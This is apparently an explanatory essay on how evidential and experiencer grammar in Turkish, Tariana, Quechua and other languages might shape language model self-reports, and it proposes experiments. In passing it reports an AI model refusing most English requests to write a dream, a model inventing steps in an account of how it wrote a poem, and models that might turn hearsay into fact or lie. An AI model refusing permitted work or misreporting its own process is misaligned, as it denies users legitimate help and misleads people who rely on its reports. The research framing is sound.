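# Evidential and Experiencer Grammar in Language Model Self-Reports

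## Evidentials, experiencers and model self-reports

Evidentiality is the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something. In some languages, a speaker who reports that a dog bit a man has to show in the verb whether he saw the bite or only heard about it. Many languages also have a way of expressing feelings that English rarely uses, in which the person who has the feeling is not the subject of the sentence. A speaker who is cold says something like "cold comes to me". Large language models generate text in many of these languages, including statements about themselves, such as that they are fairly sure of an answer or enjoy a puzzle. Hardly anyone in linguistics or AI research has studied whether the grammar affects these statements.

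### How a speaker knows

Turkish gives a compact example. A Turkish speaker who puts a verb in the past normally has to pick one of two suffixes:

- *Ayşe kazayı gör-dü* (Ayşe accident see-PAST), "Ayşe saw the accident"
- *Ayşe kazayı gör-müş* (Ayşe accident see-INDIRECT PAST), "Ayşe apparently saw the accident"

The speaker uses *gördü* to present the event as witnessed or simply known, and *görmüş* when they heard about it from somebody else or worked it out, perhaps from the look on Ayşe's face. The choice depends on the speaker's access to the event, not Ayşe's, since she does the seeing in both sentences. Linguists write the suffixes as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that change to fit the verb. Some take *-DI* to mean "I witnessed this", while others regard it as a plain past tense that leaves the source open, so that only *-mIş* carries information about how the speaker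 knows.

An evidential is a grammatical marker of how the speaker came to know something. The most common values are direct (the speaker perceived the event), inferential (the speaker worked it out from signs) and reportative (the speaker learned it from others). Turkish *-mIş* covers both inference and report. Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, marks them separately, and *A Modular Approach to Evidentiality* (Asudeh and Toivonen, 2017) uses it to show how fine the distinctions can be. To say "the dog bit him", a Tariana speaker adds *-ka* to the verb if they saw the bite, *-mahka* if they only heard the noise, *-sika* if they inferred it from a scar, and *-pidaka* if someone told them.

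English speakers can express all of this too, with phrases like "apparently", "I heard that" and "it looks like", and every language has some way to do so. But English, unlike Tariana, lets speakers leave the source out. "The dog bit him" is a complete sentence, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the writer saw the bite or heard about it from a neighbor. Asudeh and Toivonen put evidentiality in Tariana on a par with tense, a helpful comparison for English speakers because they cannot report the bite without choosing a tense, even when the time is irrelevant.

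In *Speaking about knowledge*, Aikhenvald (2023) estimates that linguists have described evidentials in more than a quarter of the world's languages, up slightly from "about a quarter" in her 2004 survey. Most of these languages are in the Americas, Asia, Africa and parts of New Guinea, with a few in Europe.

Aikhenvald distinguishes evidentiality, which marks the source of information, from epistemic modality, which marks the speaker's attitude to it as certain, likely or doubtful. On this view, evidentiality "does not have any direct connection with truth or reliability", and a speaker can lie simply by picking the wrong marker. In practice the two overlap, at least in Turkish. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, gave people sentences that always named an outside source ("according to X") and varied only how trustworthy that source was. People's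 choice of suffix changed with the source's trustworthiness. If the suffix marked only the type of source, their choice should have stayed the same. Anyone inferring a model's confidence or sources from its Turkish verbs will have to account for the suffix reflecting a little of both.

Egophoric marking, a category related to evidentiality, marks knowledge to which the speaker has privileged access, typically of his or her own actions and intentions. In Kathmandu Newar, a language of Nepal, "I went there" is *ji ana wanā*, with a long final vowel, and "he went there" is *wa ana wana*, with a short one. The vowel depends on intention as well as person. A speaker who cut the meat on purpose uses *palā*, but one who cut it by mistake uses *pala*, the form otherwise used for other people's actions. In questions, the long vowel goes with "you", because the person addressed is the one who knows.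 Egophoric marking therefore depends on a kind of inside knowledge, and researchers dispute whether language models have any such knowledge of themselves.

### Who does it and who feels it

An agent does something; an experiencer feels, perceives or thinks something. In "I kicked the door" the word "I" names an agent and in "I heard the door" an experiencer, and English grammar treats the two alike. German often does not:

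- *Mir ist kalt* (to-me is cold), "I am cold"

The version with a nominative subject, *ich bin kalt*, is possible, but it describes a person with a cold character. Hindi has the same pattern:

- *Mujhe ṭhaṇḍ lag rahī hai* (to-me cold feeling is), "I am feeling cold"

Here the verb agrees with *ṭhaṇḍ*, a feminine noun meaning "cold", so a man who is cold still uses the feminine form. Linguists call this a dative experiencer construction, after the dative, the "to me" case. English has a similar but optional construction, as in "It feels hot to me", an example from *Adposition and Case Supersenses v2.6* (2017), a manual for labeling the roles that people and things play in sentences.

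That manual defines an experiencer as an "Animate who is aware of a bodily experience, perception, emotion, or mental state". Applied strictly, this definition would let a model fill the role only if it were alive and aware, which nobody knows how to establish. It is safer to treat the experiencer as a slot in the sentence. When a chatbot writes *mir ist kalt*, the word *mir* fills the slot whether or not anything feels cold.

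### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is any statement, accurate or not, that a model makes about its own states, its confidence or the source of its knowledge. Each kind of report needs a different test because researchers have different evidence to check it against.

A model's statements about its inner states, such as "Something about this request makes me uneasy," depend a good deal on which model it is and how one asks. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues (2025) told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing, and the models produced structured first-person accounts of experience. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience to models from three other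 families, and the models consistently denied being sentient. Neither set of replies can be checked against known correct answers. The best a researcher can do is look for corroboration in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, so Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on these.

Reports of confidence are much easier to check. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers and says it is 80 percent sure of each. If about eighty are right, its confidence is well calibrated, and we can establish this without looking inside the model. The same check works in principle for epistemic markers, phrases such as "I think" or "definitely", once someone has decided what percentage each one stands for.

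A model might report the source of its knowledge by saying, "I am going by the contract you uploaded, not by anything from my training." A researcher can test such reports by planting an invented fact in the prompt and later asking the model where it learned that fact, since the researcher already knows the correct answer. Claims about training are harder to check, because few people outside the company that trained the model can search the training text, and a well-known fact will appear in it many times.

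A model that improves on one of these tests won't necessarily improve on another. A prompt in Turkish might get a model to separate information in the contract from its general knowledge without making its "80 percent" any more trustworthy. A scorer who counts every *-mIş* as a hedge will mistake reports of hearsay for expressions of doubt.

### When a report is introspective

An accurate self-report may not come from self-examination. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. This deliberately thin definition requires neither consciousness nor the direct, error-proof access that some philosophers have claimed for human introspection.

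They test it on two cases. In one, they ask Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account lists brainstorming, imagery and revision, and includes the claim that the model "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Most likely, the model had learned to write this because people write such things about their own poems. Some of the other steps are harder to dismiss. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could loosely correspond to something in the model's activations, but nothing suggests that such activity produced the description.

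The other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro, running at a low temperature, was told about the setting and asked whether its own was high or low. It described its recent replies as consistent and focused, and inferred from them that the setting was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shaped the text and the text shaped the answer. At a high temperature, the same question got a garbled and inaccurate reply. One can also object that an outside reader could have drawn the same inference from the same text, in which case the model has no special access to itself, but the example still illustrates a causal link between a model's setting and its self-report.

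Models often describe themselves accurately without inspecting their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model may give it only because its developers trained it to. The overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

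### What the training text contributes

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. In that collection, people writing in German say they are cold with *mir ist kalt*, and people writing in Turkish use *-mIş* when they pass on news. A model that has learned these patterns will presumably follow them in sentences about itself, and it needs no self-knowledge to do so.

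Human text can strongly influence how a model describes itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a model asked to write a diary entry as itself described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with details such as walks by a river, birdsong on waking or a slight heaviness in the head. It did so because people wrote the diaries in the training text. The paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots' familiar denials of being conscious, which transcripts of AI assistants make likely. If this is right, a denial in polished assistant style deserves no more automatic belief than the diary entries do.

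Models may also carry English sentence patterns into other languages. *I play of the cello* (2026) presents a test of whether multilingual models favor English constructions where the other language has its own. One of its unacceptable German sentences is *Das Wasser fühlt kalt*, a word-for-word translation of "the water feels cold". A model's report in German could therefore follow German grammar or be an English sentence in German words, and a researcher would learn quite different things from the two.

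There is evidence that models' self-descriptions change with the language of the prompt. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), describes a study from China that gave five chatbots a 60-item personality questionnaire in English and Chinese, thirty times, and found that the language alone shifted the traits in their answers. This is fairly direct evidence because a personality questionnaire consists of self-reports. In related work, MIT Sloan reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese model ERNIE gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English, whereas *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found the effect of prompt language inconsistent.

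*Do LLMs dream of electric sheep?*, an interactive study, asked four models in five languages to write down a dream. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old Anthropic model, refused 89.7 percent of the English requests and none in the other four languages, usually on the grounds that it could not dream or that it was an AI. The study also ranks the languages by how much case marking they have, from English to Basque, and finds that dreams contain fewer characters as case marking increases. The ordering is perfect, but with five languages, a perfect ordering in either direction occurs by chance about one time in sixty. Analyzing all 19,030 dreams individually does not remove this limitation, because the comparison still covers only five languages.

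Grammar is an unlikely reason for the refusals, since nothing in English grammar prevents a speaker from saying that they dream. A more plausible reason is that developers use English for much of the training in how to talk about being an AI, and that this training failed to carry over to other languages. The training text also differs between languages. In remarks that appear in The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Anthropic cautioned that some languages in its own comparison had far more data than others, or more professional writing.

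Even if a researcher ruled all this out and showed that the grammar itself changes the reports, it would not follow that the model's inner states differ between languages. A German who says *mir ist kalt* and an American who says "I'm cold" may feel the same. A speaker's choice of form reveals even less when the grammar requires them to choose one. A model's state can also change without its reports reflecting the change. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an artificially induced "pain" state changed a model's behavior but almost never showed up in its reports.

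Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A *-mIş* early in an answer could therefore make the rest of it more cautious. The suffix would then have affected the model's computation, but the added caution would not show that the model was less certain before writing it.

### Two questions and no direct test

Whether evidential and experiencer grammar changes what models report about themselves is a separate question from whether it improves those reports. Improved reports would be better calibrated or less anthropomorphic, meaning less apt to attribute human traits such as feeling, will or a body to the model.

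A language with obligatory evidentials requires speakers to mark how they know what they state, which English speakers can leave out. This could help a user who wants to know whether a chatbot read a fact in the uploaded file or guessed it, but only if the model can tell the difference. A model that cannot will still write one suffix or the other, and the result may look more informative than a bare English sentence while being no better founded. The dative experiencer has a similar limitation. It removes the agent, but *Mir ist kalt* implies a body just as plainly as "I am cold" does.

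As of December 2026, no published experiment tests either question directly. The closest work on the grammar is by Karakaş and Şimşek, who had ten models choose between *-DI* and *-mIş*. The models did not reliably follow the human pattern, and their choices varied with prompt format. But the test sentences reported claims from outside sources, never the models' own states or knowledge. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which reviews work on sources and evidential phrases in prompts, finds that existing studies mostly measure which answer a model selects, how accurate it is, or a single probability. Berg and colleagues collected self-reports of inner states from several model families, but one of their prompts specified "Only English adjectives".

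## Choosing an evidential for one's own states and for a model's knowledge

An experiment on evidentials and self-reports needs a standard for which marker is correct. If a model writes "I find this request troubling" in Tariana, the verb could carry the form for something seen, felt, inferred or heard from others, and a scorer has to know which of these would be a mistake. Grammar and custom settle most such cases for human speakers, in ways that vary by language, but nobody has settled them for models, and the right answer sometimes depends on what the experiment is meant to discover.

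### How speakers mark what they feel

Tariana speakers use the nonvisual evidential for their own bodily and mental states. This is the same *-mahka* that marks a dog bite the speaker heard but did not see. Aikhenvald contrasts two sentences:

- *Khenolena-mahka-niki nhua* (be.nauseous-NONVISUAL-fully I), "I have been very nauseous"
- *Khenolena-ka-niki diha* (be.nauseous-VISUAL-fully he), "He has been very nauseous"

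The second comes from a real occasion, when the man was vomiting in front of the speaker. Speakers explained the first by saying "I cannot see what I feel", and they rejected the nonvisual for the sick man because "one cannot feel what others feel". Tariana speakers thus treat nausea like noises and smells, as something a person perceives without seeing it.

The same form distinguishes accidents from deliberate acts. In *Tenets of the 'unseen'*, Aikhenvald gives *nu-kapi-da nu-pisa-mahka* (my-finger I-cut-NONVISUAL) for "I cut my finger by accident" and *karaka nu-pisa-ka* (chicken I-cut-VISUAL) for "I cut up the chicken". Kathmandu Newar speakers make a similar distinction with a vowel when they describe cutting meat.

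The choice of evidential depends on custom as well as on the speaker's access to the information. In Tariana, verbs such as "want" and "be unwilling" always take the nonvisual. Speakers can also use it for the feelings of a spouse or child, which they cannot feel themselves. Ordinary people use the nonvisual to describe a shaman at work, but shamans describe their own work in the visual, because a shaman "sees" everything. The verbs that always take the nonvisual matter most for models, because a model that wrote "I want to help" in correct Tariana would have to use it, and nobody could conclude from the suffix that the model had felt anything.

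Tibetan has separate forms for the speaker's own experience and for what the speaker has perceived. Aikhenvald quotes a Lhasa Tibetan speaker who had seen elephants only on television:

- *mthong-myong-med* (see-EXPERIENCE-EGOPHORIC.NEGATIVE), "I have never seen one"
- *bzang po dang snying rje mo 'dug* (nice and beautiful be.DIRECT), "they are nice and beautiful"

The speaker uses the egophoric form for their own history and the direct form, *'dug*, for what they learned about elephants by looking. By analogy, a model would use the egophoric for "I have read your file" and the direct form for "the file is untidy". A log of the conversation shows whether the model received the file, and anyone can check whether the file is untidy by opening it.

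In Quechua, evidentials are enclitics, short endings that attach to a word or phrase. Korotkova (2019), in *The subjective heart of evidentiality*, uses a standard set from Cuzco:

- *Para-sha-n=mi* (rain-PROGRESSIVE-it=DIRECT), "It is raining, I see"
- *Para-sha-n=si* (rain-PROGRESSIVE-it=REPORTED), "It is raining, I hear"
- *Para-sha-n=chá* (rain-PROGRESSIVE-it=INFERRED), "It must be raining, I gather"

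The translation of *=mi* is simplified, since Cuzco speakers also use it for reports they trust. Grzech argues in *The Non-Evidential Meaning of the Tena Kichwa 'Direct Evidential'* that in a related variety in the Ecuadorian Amazon, *=mi* marks the speaker's superior claim to know something, however they learned it. A model that writes *=mi* after a fact may therefore be vouching for the fact without claiming to have perceived it. Before treating *=mi* as a marker of direct evidence in experiments with people or models, researchers need to establish that it has this meaning in the variety they use.

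Turkish *-mIş* does something more unusual in the first person:

- *Uyu-muş-um* (sleep-INDIRECT-I), "I must have fallen asleep"

A Turkish speaker says *uyu-muş-um* ("I must have fallen asleep") after looking at the clock or finding that somebody has put a blanket over them. The plain *uyu-du-m* just means "I slept". Aikhenvald observes that an indirect evidential with "I" generally implies that the speaker lacked awareness or control, in Turkic languages and in several others. Speakers of Tukano, which is spoken near Tariana, can use the reported form for what they did while drunk. In a story in Wanano, also spoken in the region, a creature who has just come back from the dead says "I've been asleep a long time!" with the inferred form.

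Turkish speakers also say *yanıl-mış-ım* (be.mistaken-INDIRECT-I), "it turns out I was wrong", which would suit a chatbot after a correction. The speaker learns of the mistake from outside, as another person might. The Tariana nonvisual is nearly the opposite, because it presents a state as something the speaker feels. Choosing between them for a model requires a view on how the model knows about its own states.

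### Why listeners rarely dispute an evidential

If someone says "I wish my grandparents were alive", a listener can hardly answer "No, you don't", because only the speaker has access to the wish. Korotkova argues that evidentials belong with statements of this kind, because an evidential also expresses a mental state of the speaker, that of having reached a conclusion from a certain sort of evidence.

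The main support comes from what listeners can deny. In a Cuzco Quechua example, a speaker uses the direct marker to say that Inés visited her sister yesterday. "That's not true. She only visited her mother" is a normal reply. "That's not true. You didn't see this" is odd, even though the marker conveys that the speaker saw it. In Turkish, a speaker can use *-mIş* to say that California has legalized marijuana. A listener who replies "That's not true", "You are mistaken" or "I disagree" is disputing the legalization, not that the speaker heard or inferred it.

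Many linguists had attributed this to evidentials carrying background information, which a plain "no" does not dispute. Korotkova compares evidentials with a clearer case of background information, the phrase "America's largest state" in "California, America's largest state, legalized marijuana." A listener cannot dispute California's size with "That's not true" but can with "You're mistaken". Neither reply works against an evidential, so backgrounding alone does not explain the difference. Korotkova attributes it to the speaker's privileged access.

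Let *p* be the plain statement and EV(*p*) the same statement with an evidential. Each speech event *e* has a holder, who is the speaker in an ordinary statement, Alexis in "Alexis said that...", and normally the person who has to answer in a question. EV(*p*) is true in a world *w* if *p* holds at every pair ⟨*e′*, *w′*⟩ of an event and a world that is compatible with what the holder of *e* concludes in *w* from evidence of the kind the evidential marks. Hearsay markers need a weaker version, since in many languages a speaker can pass on a report and add that it is false.

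Aikhenvald, however, reports that speakers do query and correct one another's evidentials. In a Wanka Quechua exchange, one person says "They say you entered my house", using the reported marker. The other asks "Who says that?!", and the first switches to the direct marker to answer that many people saw it. This weakens the claim that evidentials are beyond challenge but is not quite a counterexample, because the second speaker demands a source without denying that the first heard a report. Korotkova accepts that listeners can attack bad logic or an untrustworthy source. They can also dismiss the speaker altogether, as in a Bulgarian reply that translates as "You have no grounds for saying that. You're just drunk." A therapist, too, may be in a position to contradict a patient about what the patient wants.

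When the speaker is a model, the listener often has more information about the evidence than the model does. A user who never uploaded a contract can naturally tell a chatbot "You didn't see any contract", and an engineer with the log can list every document and search result the model received. Korotkova discusses a human parallel from Tagalog, in which a third person who listened in on a phone call denies that the caller said what the speaker reports. Even then, Korotkova says, the third person does not know what the speaker thinks they heard. Similarly, the log shows what the model received but not what shaped its answer. If a contract was uploaded, though, researchers can delete it, ask again and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a phone call.

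A harder problem is that the holder has to be aware of the evidence as their own. Korotkova describes Alexis watching a muted video of people hunting for clues in an escape room. Someone in the video talks to a teammate and then rushes to the left corner. Alexis concludes that this person has learned from the teammate where the clue is, without noticing that the person is Alexis. A Turkish speaker reporting what Alexis said cannot then use *-mIş* to mark it as hearsay, although Alexis did hear it from the teammate.

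Models may often be in this position. A model can reread its earlier answer and correctly infer that a figure came from the uploaded file. The log would support a direct marker, but the model would only have inferred the source. The same goes for the low-temperature Gemini model that inferred its setting from how its own replies looked. A scorer who only compares the marker with the log will count a correct guess as knowledge of a source.

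Some philosophers think politeness is the only reason people don't challenge one another's self-reports. If so, users may be just as polite to chatbots. A user who would readily dispute a model's claim about the fee in a contract might not think to dispute the suffix indicating that the model read the fee there.

### The Turkish present tense

Turkish requires speakers to choose between *-DI* and *-mIş* only when they talk about the past. "I am not sure" is *emin değil-im* (sure not-I), which contains neither, so a model can answer questions about its present confidence in correct Turkish without using an evidential. If those answers were compared with English ones, neither set would grammatically mark the source of the information.

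Turkish speakers can choose to add *-mIş* to a statement about the present, as in Korotkova's *ipucu sol köşe-dey-miş* (clue left corner-at-INDIRECT), "the clue is in the left corner, I'm told". But an optional marker is not much different from the English "apparently", and Turkish was of interest because the choice is compulsory.

A question about an earlier step makes it compulsory again. Suppose a chatbot has quoted a fee and the user asks where it got the figure:

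- *Sözleşme-den al-dı-m* (contract-from take-PAST-I), "I took it from the contract"
- *Sözleşme-den al-mış-ım* (contract-from take-INDIRECT-I), "It seems I took it from the contract"

*Aldım* presents the step as something the model simply knows it did, while *almışım* presents it as something the model worked out afterwards, perhaps by comparing its answer with the contract. Researchers could test whether the choice of suffix depends on the model's evidence by keeping its earlier working in the conversation for half of the trials and deleting it for the rest. If it does, *almışım* should be more common when the working is deleted.

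Even so, the suffix here marks the source of the model's information about its own step. The word for "contract" gives the source of the fee, as it would in English. To mark the source of the fee, the suffix has to go on a statement about the fee, such as *ücret 400 lira-ymış*, "the fee was apparently 400 lira". A researcher has to decide in advance whether to score the marking of the step or of the fee.

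Turkish speakers do not always answer in the past tense when asked about past events. In *Monitoring sources of event memories*, Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016) told Turkish speakers that they would see photographs of past events and asked them what had happened. Between 23 and 32 percent of the descriptions were not in the past tense. In *Evidentiality as a Deceptive Function*, a master's thesis on lying in four languages, Tanış Şapcı (2025) had people retell short stories in writing. Truthful Turkish retellings averaged 2.74 past-tense verbs and 0.61 present-tense verbs after a silent video, but 1.27 and 1.97 after an audio recording. Tanış Şapcı made the recordings in a neutral tense to avoid suggesting an evidential, and the participants probably carried that tense over into their retellings.

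A model would probably do the same with a prompt in the present tense. If the researcher writes the prompt in the past tense, it will already contain *-DI* or *-mIş*, and the model may copy that marker. A Tibetan speaker who asks "Did Tashi go to the restaurant?" with the direct marker is asking the listener to answer from what they saw, so a user who asks a model this way has already suggested what kind of evidence the model has.

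### Matching a model's sources to evidentials

No grammar has a marker for knowledge that comes from training on text. But Tariana speakers have had to choose evidentials for information from a series of new media, and Aikhenvald has followed their choices since the early 1990s.

| Source | Tariana evidential |
|---|---|
| Reading and translation | Assumed |
| Television and internet | Visual |
| Short-wave radio | Nonvisual |
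| Telephone and WhatsApp | Nonvisual, visual or reported, depending on the speaker |

Speakers' choices of evidential for phone calls show how such a convention develops. One man made his first call in 1996 and described what he heard in the nonvisual. He still did so in 2012, when he did not own a phone. Also in 2012, an aspiring politician who used a mobile phone every day chose the visual, explaining that he had talked to the woman "as if I saw her". The first man later used the visual too, for WhatsApp messages. An older woman who depended on relatives to record her messages used the reported form. Aikhenvald attributes the differences to each speaker's familiarity with the technology.

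The speakers also marked different things. The politician put the visual marker on the act of being told, "she said to me", whereas the older woman put the reported marker on what she had been told by phone, "our daughter is fine". Receiving a message is different from knowing that its contents are true, and this difference matters when the message is a prompt.

For a fact in the prompt, there is a good case for the direct form in "the contract puts the fee at 400 lira", because the model has the wording in its input. The reported form fits "the fee is 400 lira" better, because the model relies on the contract for that claim. Speakers of Shipibo-Konibo, a language of Peru, make a similar distinction. They use the direct evidential for what they watch on television and prefer the reported one for what they read in a newspaper, a book or a web page without pictures. When Tibetan speakers retold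 a comic strip, some used hearsay forms, some used direct perception forms, and others used an inferential form, treating the drawings as signs of what the characters had done.

The assumed evidential is the strongest candidate for a fact that a model learned in training. Tariana speakers use it for what they have read, which they treat as generally available knowledge, and for what they conclude from common sense. A model that names the capital of Peru has seen the answer in many passages and normally cannot identify a particular one as its source. The reported form is also defensible, since people wrote most of those passages, and it becomes the better choice when a model remembers who said something as well as what they said. The reported form may also be better for obscure facts, because Tariana speakers prefer the assumed form for knowledge that they expect the listener to share.

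Turkish is less helpful here, because a speaker born in 1990 will say *savaş 1945'te bit-ti* (war 1945-in end-PAST), "the war ended in 1945", with the same *-DI* that an eyewitness would use. A model could therefore correctly use *-DI* both for a famous date from its training and for a line it has just read. Cuzco *=mi* raises the same difficulty if the speaker trusts the source.

The right evidential for a computed result depends on how the model computed it. A sum done without tools naturally takes an inferential marker or, in Tariana, the assumed form, which covers reasoning without visible traces. The Tariana inferred form requires such traces, as when a speaker sees grease on their uncle's hands and says that he has fried some chicken. If the model runs a program and reads off the total, one can argue for the direct form, since the total is in the input. But a Tariana man who looked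 up his bank balance used the inferred form when he told Aikhenvald about it, because he had seen the statement and she had not. A chatbot with a private tool is in much the same position toward its user. The egophoric would suit "I multiplied the two figures" if the model has some special knowledge of having done so.

A claimed feeling is the most awkward case. A human speaker of Tariana would say "I feel uneasy" in the nonvisual. A model that does the same presents its unease as something it perceives. With an inferential marker, or Turkish *-mIş*, the model would claim only to have concluded from its own words that it is uneasy, a conclusion a reader could draw equally well. A model that denies having feelings because its developers trained it to say so could arguably even use the reported form.

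Scoring the nonvisual as correct assumes that the model feels something, while scoring the inferential as correct assumes that it has no special access to the feeling. It seems better not to score this case. Researchers could instead record which marker the model uses and test whether that changes when they alter the model's internal state.

When Tariana speakers have more than one source for the same fact, they prefer the visual evidential, then the nonvisual, the inferred, the reported and the assumed. In Tuyuca, spoken in the same region, a single glimpse at any time is enough to justify the visual. By this rule, a model should mark a fact it finds in the prompt as coming from the prompt, even if it had already learned the fact in training. The marker would be correct but would not show whether the model could have stated the fact without the prompt. Putting invented facts in the prompt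 avoids this problem, because the model could not have learned them in training.

Tariana speakers have a strong reason to choose the right evidential, since a wrong one can bring an accusation of incompetence or even sorcery. A model that learns evidentials by predicting text gets no comparable correction. It is trained to predict the marker the writer chose, and the writer's sources were different from the model's.

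### Whether speakers of evidential languages track sources better

Most of the evidence suggests that people who mark their sources in every sentence about the past do not keep better track of those sources than other people do. If they did, there would be some reason to hope that the same grammar could help a model.

Ünal and colleagues first checked that the grammar affected what people said. They had 14 English speakers and 12 Turkish speakers describe photographs of everyday events. Each of the 16 main events came in two versions, one showing the action under way and the other showing its aftermath, such as a woman beside a floating bubble. In their past-tense descriptions, the Turkish speakers used *-DI* for 73 percent of the actions they saw and *-mIş* for 64 percent of those they had to infer. The English speakers never marked their evidence.

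The Turkish speakers' choice also depended on how much they had to infer. They used *-mIş* 81 percent of the time for the half of the aftermath pictures that drew it most often, such as a wrapped present next to paper and scissors, and 48 percent of the time for the other half, which included the bubble. The researchers asked 24 other English speakers whether they had seen or inferred each event, and these speakers' answers correlated with the Turkish suffixes at 0.62. English speakers evidently notice the same gradual difference, although they don't mark it on the verb. Since Turkish speakers don't always use *-mIş* for events they have to infer, not every *-DI* after an inference should be scored as a model's error.

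Next, in a memory test, 48 speakers of each language studied photographs for three seconds each. Some photographs showed the aftermath of an action, and participants later saw that action under way. Half of them had to say whether they had seen it before, and the other half could also answer "inferred". A separate task checked that the two language groups had similar memory in general. People in both groups sometimes claimed to have seen actions they had only inferred, even when they could answer "inferred". The pattern of errors was equivalent in the two languages.

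If models behave the same way, they will mention their sources more often when prompted in Turkish but will not identify those sources more accurately. To test this, a researcher would need a second measure that does not depend on the suffix, such as a multiple-choice question, asked in both languages, about whether a fact came from the file or from the model's general knowledge.

An earlier study did find a difference between the languages, but it favored English. As Ünal and colleagues describe it, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) had English speakers, Turkish speakers and Turkish-English bilinguals read 30 sentences. Some presented their content as firsthand and others as secondhand, through *-mIş* in Turkish or a word like "allegedly" in English. The participants then saw the same sentences mixed with 30 new ones and said which they had read and in which form. English speakers did equally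 well with both kinds, but the two Turkish-speaking groups recognized fewer of the secondhand sentences and tended to remember them as firsthand.

Tosun and colleagues suggest that Turkish speakers discount information marked with *-mIş*. Ünal and colleagues point out that the groups in that study had different tasks, because remembering a separate word differs from remembering a verb ending, and that the study did not check whether the groups had equally good memories to begin with. The study also tested memory for how other people had presented information, whereas a self-report concerns one's own sources.

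A model that summarizes a Turkish document may change *-mIş* to *-DI*, presenting hearsay as fact. This should do little harm while the original stays in the prompt, because the model can consult it, unlike Tosun's readers. The change is more dangerous when an agent, a model that works through a long task in steps, keeps only its own summary. To test for this, a researcher could give the model the same facts with each suffix, have it write a summary, remove the document and then ask which facts were hearsay.

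Findings from research on children are mixed. Korean also has evidential endings, and psychologists have compared three- and four-year-olds learning Korean with English-speaking children, testing knowledge of the endings separately from understanding of sources. Ünal and colleagues conclude from work on Turkish and other languages that children understand where knowledge comes from before they master the markers, so they are unlikely to learn this from the grammar.

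In one study of Turkish three- to six-year-olds, the children's use of evidentials was unrelated to how well they could say how they had learned what was in a container. Their use of *-mIş* did predict how well they remembered which of two people had told them something, even though *-mIş* does not identify the person. Tanış Şapcı cites research that better supports the idea that grammar helps, in which English-speaking four-year-olds were more easily misled by secondhand information than Turkish-speaking children of the same age.

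Language models may well develop in the opposite order from children. A child sees and hears things for years before mastering *-mIş*, whereas a language model's training text includes the suffix from the start, and the model has no experience of seeing or hearing to connect with it. Models would then probably write convincing evidentials before they could tell their sources apart, if they ever could.

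In a thesis on lying, Tanış Şapcı studied deliberate misreporting by 217 participants, who wrote in English, French, Turkish or Japanese. Each participant watched six short stories as silent videos and heard six others as audio recordings. They retold half of the twelve truthfully, and for the other half they had to deceive someone close to the main character by changing at least three of the character's actions. In one story, Mary tears up a photograph, and participants who lied about it had to convince her partner that she had not. The false retellings contained 41 percent more direct evidentials than the truthful ones in Turkish, and 46 percent more in Japanese. Tanış Şapcı suggests that participants wanted to sound certain when they lied.

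This result is weaker than it looks because the lies were also longer. The Turkish lies had over 50 percent more words than the truthful retellings. Dividing the average number of direct evidentials by the average number of words gives about 12.8 per hundred words in truthful accounts of the videos and 12.0 in the lies. For the audio stories, the rate falls from 6.9 to 5.5. Tanış Şapcı recommends that future studies adjust for length. In Japanese, the rate per verb rises slightly in the lies. But the Japanese direct form is a verb without an evidential, and its counts are almost identical to those for past-tense verbs, so narrating more events would be enough to produce the increase.

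The Turkish participants never used *-mIş* when they truthfully retold a story they had only heard, although textbook grammar calls for it. Tanış Şapcı suggests that they may have treated the narrator's voice as firsthand information, like a news broadcast. Their use of the present tense must also have contributed. If people can omit the marker even when their source is obviously secondhand, its absence from a model's answer is weak evidence of where the model got its information.

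The cautious prediction is that a model instructed to lie in Turkish will use *-DI* about as readily as when it tells the truth. The same may hold when it makes something up by mistake. A test should count *-DI* and *-mIş* as shares of the verbs that could take either, so that a model doesn't appear more deceptive merely because it writes more.

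## Choosing experiencer constructions and judging how human they sound

A chatbot writing in Russian can introduce the same opinion with *ja dumaju*, "I think", or with *mne kažetsja* (to-me seems), "it seems to me". To test whether the wording affects how human the model sounds, a researcher needs pairs like this in one language and a way to measure the effect. Finding the pairs is fairly easy, but measuring the effect is harder because a model can sound human by seeming to make choices or by seeming to have feelings, and a dative experiencer like *mne* may reduce one impression without reducing the other.

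### Pairs of constructions

| Language | Dative experiencer | Nominative partner | No experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | *mujhe lagtā hai ki* (to-me seems that) | *maiṁ soctā hūṁ ki* (I think that) | *lagtā hai ki* |
| Russian | *mne kažetsja, čto* (to-me seems that) | *ja dumaju, čto* (I think that) | *kažetsja, čto* |
| German | *mir scheint, dass* (to-me seems that) | *ich glaube, dass* (I believe that) | *es scheint, dass* |
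| Icelandic | *mér virðist að* (to-me seems that) | *ég held að* (I think that) | *svo virðist sem* |

The two members of a pair don't mean quite the same thing. *Mne kažetsja* is more tentative than *ja dumaju*, and *mir scheint* sounds bookish next to *ich glaube*. If readers found the dative version less human, they might be reacting to the doubt or the formality. It helps to use the same root on both sides:

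- *Ja grušču* (I be.sad), "I am sad"
- *Mne grustno* (to-me sad), "I feel sad"

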